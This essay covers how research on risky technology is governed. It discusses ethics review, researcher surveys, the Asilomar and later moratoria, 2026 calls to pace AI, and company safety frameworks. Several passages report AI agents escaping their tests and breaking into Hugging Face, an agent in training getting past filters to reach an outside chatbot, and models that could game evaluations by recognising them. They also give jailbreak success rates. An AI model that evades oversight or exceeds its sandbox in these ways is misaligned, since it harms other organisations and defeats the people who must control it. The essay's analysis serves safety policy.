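The sample was small. The later journal version, *Ethics and society review*, gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of 37 to 77 per cent for the first figure and 87 to 100 per cent for the second, which imply about 26 respondents. People whose grants depend on a review also have some reason to be polite about it, although the team had outsiders conduct the interviews. A researcher may also sincerely believe that a review influenced her project when it only changed how she described it. A stronger test would compare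 the research plans before and after review with those of similar projects that had no review.

One project did change in a way that outsiders could have recognised. Its researchers wanted to predict the toxicity of new chemicals, and while writing their statement they realised that somebody could use the same program to design poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel thought this was not enough for a tool so attractive to malicious users. The researchers then consulted officials in government, people in industry and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. At their request, the panel's staff began work on a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

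Stanford HAI (2024) reports that by November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals and over $67 million of research. Bias was the most common risk, arising in 80 per cent of the institute's projects. Deliberate misuse arose in 61 per cent, worsening inequality in 60 per cent, and harm from errors or malfunctions in 34 per cent. People already know to look for these risks, and the form applicants fill in gives them examples. The review is probably better at making researchers act on known dangers than at finding unknown ones.

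It also takes a lot of expert time. David Magnus, one of its founders, says in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A* that the biggest challenge is scale, comparing larger numbers of proposals with 35 or 40 in a year.

### The NeurIPS impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical questions and possible consequences for society, good and bad. The organisers accepted about 1,900 of the nearly 9,500 papers submitted that year and rejected four on ethical grounds.

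Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos analysed a sample of 300 statements in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). The statements covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, among other topics, but varied greatly in how specific they were and how they treated uncertainty. This variation is unsurprising, because a researcher who proves a theorem about optimisation may have little to say except that better optimisation helps people do both good and bad things more efficiently.

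In *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that a conference needs to give authors better incentives, clearer guidance and more opportunity for open discussion. By then NeurIPS had dropped the requirement. Since 2021 it has used a checklist that includes a question about whether authors discussed possible negative effects on society. A checklist is quicker to complete and can refer authors to guidance, but it moves the exercise back towards compliance.

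Both versions come at the end of the work. Bernstein and colleagues argue that by the time researchers write a paper, they have already chosen their data, their methods and whom to consult. A statement written at that stage might influence the next project, but it can do little to change the current one, though in rare cases it may lead the conference to reject the paper.

### What AI researchers think of the public

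Inclusion depends on researchers believing that outsiders have something to teach them. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London invited 99,516 researchers who had published on AI and related subjects to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 responses. The team published the first results in *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025). Tech Brew (2025) quotes the team's complaint that researchers' varied opinions are "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

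A further paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, March 2026), compared the answers with those from a 2023 survey of the British public.

| | AI researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits outweigh or balance the risks** | 87% | 57% |
| **Risks outweigh the benefits** | 9% | 28% |
| **AI could not have, or will not have, a positive impact on people's lives** | Under 1% | 36% |

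The two groups agreed much more about harms. Both chose disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as the top three. This agreement removes one excuse for leaving the public out of responsible innovation, the claim that ordinary people worry about the wrong things.

The researchers also wrote down their greatest worry about AI. Only about 3 per cent named existential risk, while nearly a quarter mentioned some form of bad or careless use. O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3 per cent as a corrective to public debate about extinction, and Karanam, a member of the team, contrasts the researchers' answers with the many headlines about an existential threat from AI. The other 97 per cent may also have worried about existential risk, since they could give only their greatest worry. A further 4 per cent named alignment and control, the problem of keeping AI in line with human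 values and under human control. The answers are from 2024, well before AI agents broke out of their tests and got into other companies' computers, and some respondents might answer differently now.

Two thirds of the researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects in the real world. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, since people who develop a technology have often found it easy to shift responsibility for its effects onto its users. But the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation found that researchers tended to think the public's concerns come from a lack of knowledge, a view social scientists call a deficit model. The researchers wanted to involve the public "downstream, not upstream", in how people use AI rather than in what researchers build. As Stilgoe and colleagues describe it, inclusion has to start upstream. For example,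 the chest-scan program's developers could have consulted patients about the colour of the screen and still have left out the blurry scans.

### Vague, toothless or captured?

Even supporters of responsible innovation find it vague. Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues (2013) concede in the first sentence of *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* that it "lacks definition and clarity, both in concept and practice". The review in *Synthesizing an implementation framework* searched about 225 documents for those that proposed criteria people could put into practice, and kept only 29. Supporters can reply that the terms have to be general enough to cover balloons as well as software, and that each field can make them specific. Stanford did so by asking applicants to say whose interests their project leaves out and what could go wrong if the tool malfunctions. But where nobody has made the terms specific,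 a laboratory can call almost anything responsible innovation.

That makes the term useful for public relations. Some of the literature recommends involving citizens early to get their "buy-in", and the 2019 review notes that this need not change the product. A reasonable check is to ask the organisers, before a consultation begins, which decisions it could change. SPICE passes this check because the funders delayed the project's test while they waited for more work on the public's views. A company fails it if it invites the public to discuss a model it has already scheduled for release next week.

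In *Where are the politics in responsible innovation?* (2014), Michiel van Oudheusden raised a deeper objection, that advocates of responsible innovation paid too little attention to power, including the power to decide who takes part in a discussion and what it is about. Commercial pressure makes this worse. A researcher who concludes that her project should not go ahead may lose her grant, and a firm that reaches the same conclusion may lose its market to a rival. Most of the AI researchers in the UCL survey thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting their field's priorities. Defenders can answer that Stilgoe and colleagues wrote their framework for funders, who do have power, and that EPSRC and Stanford both used that power when they made money or permission depend on a review. But this works only for as long as the funder wants to use its power.

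That changed quickly in the European Union. Under Horizon 2020, responsible research and innovation was supposed to run through the whole programme, and it also had a dedicated budget of about €460 million, less than 1 per cent of the total. Novitzky and colleagues reported in Science in 2020 that the programme had not consistently integrated ideas such as ethics and public engagement. Its successor, Horizon Europe, has no equivalent dedicated programme and uses the phrase much less prominently. Parts of the idea survive under other names, such as open science and citizen engagement. That may be enough for those parts, but making papers free to read does not prompt researchers to question their aims.

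Public funders also have little influence over companies that build AI with their own money. O'Donovan and colleagues note that more than three quarters of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations. They expect it to become harder to hear from AI researchers as companies, which have reasons to be secretive, do more of the research. However, Microsoft set up a research ethics programme in 2013 that considers effects on communities as well as on individual subjects, which Bernstein and colleagues describe as unfortunately rare. They suggest that a company could copy Stanford's method by requiring a review before it gives a team an intern or a new post. Requiring a review before granting computing time would probably have more influence on a team that wants to train a large model. The reviewers would work for the company whose plans they were questioning, and somebody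 would have to give them the authority to reject those plans.

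## When researchers agree to hold back their own work

If a company drops a dangerous project, a rival may take it up. Researchers have sometimes tried to prevent this by agreeing to a moratorium, a halt to a line of work until stated conditions are met. Molecular biologists set the best-known example in 1974, and people who want to slow down AI still cite it.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he put the experiment off. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a much easier method, so many other laboratories could soon do similar experiments.

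In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter on behalf of a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They asked only for care in experiments with other animal DNA. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The pause therefore covered few kinds of experiment and had an approximate date for review. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes the pause as voluntary and widely accepted.

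About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, admitted that the hazards had proved extremely difficult to evaluate, and gave this ignorance as their reason for caution. They nevertheless concluded that most of the work should go ahead, provided that researchers planned containment as part of each experiment and matched it to the estimated risk. They proposed four levels:

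| Level | Expected hazard | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimal** | Well understood and very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking |
| **Low** | A new organism, but probably no more harmful than the original | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| **Moderate** | A real chance of disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, weakened bacteria |
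| **High** | Possibly severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, filtered or incinerated exhaust, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

A researcher who wanted to copy random pieces of monkey DNA in bacteria had to work at the moderate containment level, because primate DNA is the most likely to contain hidden viruses that can infect people. The low level was usually enough for frog DNA. Some experiments, such as those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs, had to wait.

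The physical barriers were mostly familiar from hospital laboratories. The new idea was biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory and DNA carriers that could not spread to other bacteria. Berg and colleagues expected this to make the experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude", but told researchers to test the weakened organisms rigorously before relying on them.

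NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They had four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and were stricter than the Asilomar rules in several respects. Researchers who ignored them could lose their grants, but companies that used their own money didn't have to follow them.

The rules became looser as evidence came in. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to start an epidemic. NIH scientists also put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, and reported in 1979 that mice exposed to the bacteria were much less likely to become infected than mice exposed to the virus itself. NIH relaxed the guidelines that year and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. As Berg and colleagues had intended, protection was strongest at the beginning and changed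 as assessments of the risk changed.

### Self-restraint or a narrow question?

Supporters of Asilomar see it as proof that scientists can govern themselves. The researchers warned of the risks before anyone was hurt, gave up experiments they wanted to do, and returned to work under rules that other countries largely copied. The pause also did not ruin the field. By 1978 bacteria were making human insulin, which diabetics could buy a few years later.

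The pause may not have prevented any harm. Later experiments suggest that the danger was small, and James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter. But nobody could have known in 1974 that the danger was small, and the research needed to find out took several years.

Critics object that the organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the meeting's agenda. Berg and colleagues gave only one sentence to the technique's future use in industry, medicine and agriculture, and placed any serious problems there in "the longer term". Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided both to impose the moratorium and to lift it, although they were making public policy.

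Some of those scientists also had a financial interest. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Both men had agreed to limits on their own research, so this does not show bad faith. But people who want work to continue will ask how to do it safely, and may not ask whether to do it or who will own the results. The panel that reviewed the SPICE balloon had to consider the purpose and future of the research as well as its physical safety, whereas nobody at Asilomar had that job.

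Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggest that outsiders could have taken part. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months and appointed a board of residents to study them. Its members included a nurse, an engineer and a man who ran a heating-oil business. After hearing from scientists on both sides, they recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards.

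The narrow agenda was probably also one reason the meeting succeeded. Biologists could agree in four days on how to contain a bacterium, but hardly on whether parents should choose their children's genes. Leaving out such questions meant that society had to argue about them later, when companies were already selling modified crops and researchers could already edit embryos.

### Influenza, embryos and mirror bacteria

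In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. People call such work gain-of-function research because it gives a virus a new ability. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause. It lasted a year, until they declared that its aims had been met in some countries and would soon be met in others. After accidents at its own laboratories, the US government stopped funding some of this research from 2014 to 2017, and a presidential order in May 2025 again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

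A pause on editing human embryos for pregnancy failed. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the method was safe enough and society broadly agreed to it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had urged him to stop, but none alerted the public. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called for a moratorium of fixed length. Each country would then decide for itself, but only after giving notice and consulting others.

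The warning about mirror life came much earlier in the technology's development. Many molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and life uses only one of the two. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems often recognise germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should make such an organism without convincing evidence that it would be safe. The group thought it was at least ten years away, and some members had hoped to make one themselves. Researchers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where the work should stop. This is difficult to decide because mirror molecules on their own may make useful drugs.

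| | Who could break the pause? | Could others see a breach? | Was there a test for restarting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA** | Many laboratories, most of them publicly funded | Usually, when the results came out | Yes: a planned meeting, then containment to match the risk |
| **Flu viruses** | A few dozen well-equipped laboratories | Usually, when the results came out | Only loosely: governments should have rules in place |
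| **Edited embryos** | Anyone with a fertility clinic and a skilled biologist | Often not until a pregnancy or birth | Safety and broad agreement, with no way to measure either |
| **Mirror bacteria** | Very few laboratories, none of them close | Probably, because it would take many steps | Convincing evidence of safety, still undefined |

### When voluntary restraint holds

Researchers are more likely to keep a promise to stop if breaking it would gain them little and others would notice. Suppose a laboratory would gain g by secretly carrying on and lose L if others found out, and that the chance of their finding out is d. A purely selfish laboratory will keep its promise only if dL is greater than g, or:

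d > g / L

If secret work is worth $1 billion and getting caught would cost $4 billion, others must have at least a one in four chance of noticing to deter it. Most biologists in 1974 were not purely selfish, and they also had little to gain from breaking the agreement and much to lose. Waiting a few months might mean losing credit for a discovery, but breaking the agreement could end a career, because anyone who wanted credit for the forbidden experiment had to publish it. He Jiankui expected fame and seems to have thought people would admire him once the twins were born.

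A single defector can end a pause. In February 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues abroad not to publish results that might help someone build an atomic bomb. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published anyway that spring, and two German scientists who read about this line of research wrote to their government about its military use. If each member of a group independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a promise, the chance that everyone keeps it is 77 per cent in a group of five but only 8 per cent in a group of fifty. The pause on recombinant DNA research held better than this arithmetic suggests because the laboratories were not independent of one another and shared funders, journals and a reputation.

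Researchers also need something useful to do during the pause. Biologists used theirs to develop weakened bacteria and design rules, which gave them grounds for restarting. If researchers can only wait, they have less and less reason to keep waiting. Voluntary restraint seldom lasts long without outside support. NIH rules replaced the Asilomar agreement within about sixteen months, and even those needed enforcing. In 1977 it emerged that researchers in San Francisco had copied the rat insulin gene using a carrier that NIH had not yet certified.

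### Four appeals to slow down AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the companies refused. They cited human germline modification and gain-of-function research as evidence that society could pause a technology, though neither precedent is encouraging.

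No leading company announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but Google was training its Gemini model by May, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Most signatories had no training run to stop, so they were asking other people to hold back. The letter also did not specify how to measure whether a new system was more powerful than GPT-4.

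In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says a pause made little sense at the time because developers would not have known what to do with it. Models could not yet deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant extent, so he compares studying their alignment then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This seems only partly right. Developers could have used six months to agree on tests and reporting rules, as the biologists did before anyone knew how dangerous recombinant DNA was, but developers would have had much less to study than they have now.

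The October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence. It went further than the six-month pause sought in the 2023 letter and had broader support. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* mentions Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and an adviser to the Pope among its supporters. The statement requires broad scientific agreement and public support before the ban ends, which at least sets a test for restarting, though nobody has said how many scientists would have to agree. Like that letter, it was mainly an appeal by outsiders to governments and companies.

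"Pacing the Frontier", a public statement of July 2026, came from employees of AI companies. By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed it, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the signatory list (akrolsmir, 2026). The signatories include people who could slow the work, which makes this appeal more like the letter of 1974. But Berg and his colleagues ran their own laboratories and could cancel an experiment immediately, whereas most employees of an AI company can't cancel a training run. Nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some felt they had something to lose.

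The head of one of those companies then took up the phrase. In September 2026 Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI capabilities and gave two reasons. AI systems were starting to help build their successors, which could make progress too fast for people to control. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

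1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

He was not asking anyone to stop training models. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent the time on safety.

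Altman agreed that companies should pace the frontier and promised the same access for evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* adds that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, while President Trump refused a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The second and third steps need governments, but the first needed only the companies' consent, and Anthropic and OpenAI began to carry it out within weeks, though they gave evaluators less access than they had promised.

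### Pachocki's common limit

Two months later, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested how companies might define a shared limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes measuring models by how well they predict text. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next. Its log-perplexity is the average:

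−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / N

Lower scores are better. A perfect predictor would score zero, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score about 0.69. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a collection of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen in training, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). OpenAI saw major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity in models that scored below 0.8. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but says he does not know what they will be.

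Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit, based on this score and other measurements, and not pass it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the programs that now monitor models' written reasoning. The limit would provide a stopping point and the milestone a test for restarting, which the 2023 letter lacked. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he named no first limit and no date. Altman supported the idea, but The Vanguard USA found no reports of any other developer agreeing to it.

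Comparing companies' scores would require adjusting for how their models divide text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, and the negative logarithms sum to 140 for each. A model that splits the passage into 200 tokens scores 0.70, while one that splits it into 250 scores 0.56 and appears to be far past the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives both models 0.14, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment was easy. The companies would also need shared test passages that no model had seen in training, which is harder because nobody outside OpenAI can use its private code.

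A more serious problem is that the score mainly measures pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, differed little on this measure. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years by training models further after pretraining and by having them reason at length. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed that progress. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness, and it is a good reason to take his "other measurements" seriously.

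### Would restraint hold for AI?

AI has one advantage over biology, but the comparison is otherwise discouraging. Few companies can train the most powerful models, because training them takes huge numbers of scarce chips. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) describes this hardware as the best means governments have of monitoring and controlling development.

Companies can gain a lot by breaking an agreement. EconoTimes says that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do, citing Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. A biologist who waited in 1974 risked losing credit for a discovery, whereas an AI company that waits may lose customers, investors and staff. OpenAI has complained that its pause in September put it at a disadvantage. Competition law also makes coordination harder, because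 it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination will need government support for legal reasons.

#### Other countries

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports his estimate that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. This estimate is a problem for his September plan, because a slowdown of a year or two would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too.

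Amodei's answer is to limit China's access to advanced chips, which might lengthen the American lead and allow a slowdown. But these limits also give China a reason not to cooperate. According to Alberto, the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers. American companies can still slow down by a few months without losing their lead, so the objection applies much more to long pauses than to short ones.

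In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included everyone. If he would, he and those who want a ban disagree about whether China would keep its word; otherwise, they disagree about whether AI can be built safely at all, which better verification would not settle.

#### The cost of waiting

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. If he is right, a year's delay could lead to a great many deaths. This is the strongest argument against a long pause, and the people harmed by the delay would mostly be patients, who have no say in it. But a slowdown need not delay every benefit equally. Hospitals and researchers could keep using existing models while developers held back the next ones. A company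 could also move staff from making models more capable to making them safer without withdrawing anything. The harm from a delay depends on how much better the delayed models would have been at medicine, which nobody can measure in advance.

#### Who gains from a pause

Rules written by the leading companies may also protect them from competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. EconoTimes suggests that a pause could delay strict laws, keep smaller companies from catching up and let the leaders concentrate on profits. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to serve its own interests. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*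 (2026) also reports the economist Alex Tabarrok's reply that companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of sight, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public.

People who stand to gain from a proposal can still be right about it, and Boyer's later fortune does not show that the 1974 pause was a mistake. Which rule the companies propose matters more. Requiring every developer to pay for expensive tests would burden small companies most. A limit on the most capable models would restrict the leading companies first and let others catch up, so it is harder to explain as self-protection, provided that the leaders do not set the limit themselves.

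#### Checking compliance

Biologists had to publish a forbidden experiment to benefit from it, but an AI company can benefit from a secret model by using it to write code or help train the next one. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a similar complaint about a pretraining delay that Anthropic announced in November, because outsiders saw neither the original start date nor any independent evidence of the new one. Evaluators inside the company could check such dates, which is the best argument for making these evaluators the first step. They raise d in the formula above.

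Some breaches of an agreement to hold back research would be much harder to detect than others. A large training run occupies a data centre for weeks, but a researcher can discover a more efficient training method with far less equipment. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, warns that if companies limit only the models they train, they will keep accumulating such methods, and capabilities could jump when the limit ends. He would rather cap how much computing power companies use. A company may also be unaware of its own breach. For about a week in July 2026, OpenAI did not know that its agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

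#### Knowing when to restart

The 2023 paper *Coordinated Pausing* described how AI developers could pause work together if one of them discovered that a model had dangerous abilities. A developer whose model failed an agreed test would stop certain work and tell the others, who would stop related work too. They would restart once they had put adequate precautions in place. An advantage of this scheme is that a failed test starts the pause, so companies need not agree beforehand on when AI will become dangerous.

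A pause still requires a test for restarting, and this is where AI differs most from the 1974 case. NIH could expose mice to altered bacteria and count how many fell ill. Stein-Perlman doubts that AI developers know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or will find a way soon. A model that recognises tests could pass them without being safe. Companies could instead agree on narrower conditions that outsiders can check, such as closing every route to the internet that agents used in earlier escapes, or showing that monitors catch most of the sabotage that testers attempt. Meeting these conditions would give the companies specific work to do during the pause, though it would not prove that the next model was safe.

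Someone would also have to act if a company restarted too early. Amodei's second essay proposed that Congress empower an agency to set thresholds and block models that pass them without adequate safeguards. According to UA.News, OpenAI has not explained what should happen to a company that breaks the rules. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 and agreed to develop common safety standards. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

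## How AI companies decide whether to train and release a model

American law does not require a company to get permission before releasing a model, and the White House accord did not change that. Each developer therefore decides for itself, usually under a published safety framework that sets the safeguards required at each level of model capability. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

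### The steps of a decision

Under OpenAI's framework, a decision goes through five steps:

1. OpenAI defines dangerous abilities in advance. It has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.
2. Its staff and outside experts test whether a model has reached a level.
3. If it has, OpenAI must put safeguards in place. At the High level it needs them before release, and at the Critical level it also needs them while it is still developing the model.
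4. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.
5. When OpenAI releases the model, it publishes a system card, a long document describing the tests and safeguards.

The thresholds need a good deal of interpretation. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and exploit them without human help. OpenAI has to decide how many systems count as "many". A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal.

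### From "shown to be dangerous" to "cannot rule out"

Since 2025, the leading AI companies have increasingly added safeguards when they could not rule out that a model had a dangerous ability, instead of waiting for tests to show that it did.

Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it at least doubles a novice's chance of completing the steps towards a biological weapon. In a small trial, novices with the model are 1.6 times as likely to complete them as novices without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.0 to 2.5. The true figure could easily be below 2, but it could also be above it. A company that waits for proof of danger therefore adds no safeguards, while one that has to rule the danger out must add them. If a much larger trial narrowed the interval to between 1.3 and 1.9, neither company would need safeguards.

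A company has less reason to test carefully if it needs safeguards only after danger is proven, because a small, careless trial rarely proves anything and so helps it avoid them. It has more reason to test well if it must add safeguards unless it can rule the danger out, since a poor trial would leave it with safeguards that a better one might have shown to be unnecessary.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards as a precaution. These were for models that could substantially help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could not rule out the possibility, as it had for earlier models. In one of its trials, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with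 Opus 4 as people who had only the internet. Anthropic added filters against questions about such weapons and made the model's weights harder to steal.

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse websites and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

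GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI put at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that level in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached it. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of how well models turn known flaws into working attacks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5 per cent at best, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026).

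A model may get a perfect score on a public test because the answers were in its training data. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, that became public only between June and August. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported before. Experts also tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. It found a way to run commands on a computer once its browser opened a file, and a way to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user's account.

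Experts can watch a model break into a browser, but nobody can ethically let a novice try to build a biological weapon with a model's help. Better evidence replaced the "cannot rule out" conclusion about Astra in less than four weeks, while companies may have to act on that conclusion indefinitely in biology.

The approach will restrict some harmless models, and safeguards also get in the way of legitimate users. OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including cyber defense and long tasks with no obvious connection to security. In response, it is giving the model's full cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and later to more defenders. This seems reasonable, although a small hospital with no security team may need the help most and be among the last to get it.

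### Whether the safeguards are good enough

A company can still release a model that reaches a threshold, but it must first judge whether its safeguards are good enough. The standard for that judgment is vaguer than the threshold itself. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September because it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

Part of its evidence was a set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is:

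1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

The true figure could be higher, because attackers invent prompts that are not in the test, or lower, because OpenAI also uses separate programs to detect and block misuse. The calculation still shows why the company cannot rely on refusals alone.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat what its agents had done in July. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and left tempting openings to attack the surrounding computers. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to use these openings in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a model that recognised it was being tested would also avoid them. By the rule of three, even 300 tests without an attempt would be compatible with a true rate of one attempt per 100 runs.

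Critical is the highest level on OpenAI's scale. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that the company may need another level for cybersecurity, because a model can now become much better at breaking into computers without crossing any threshold.

### What OpenAI did when the evidence was bad

Companies wrote their frameworks mainly for release decisions, but in 2026 some of the worst incidents involved models that were still in training or testing. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. It delayed a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model's development specifically because of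 its cyber abilities.

Such a pause can be expensive. Astra's training used more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At $3 per chip per hour, leaving that many chips idle for two weeks would cost the company about $100 million. The loss would probably be smaller, because the company can use the chips for other work.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting more of its work, after an agent in a training run got past the company's filters and consulted a chatbot on the internet. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had resumed by mid-November, after cutting the models off from the internet.

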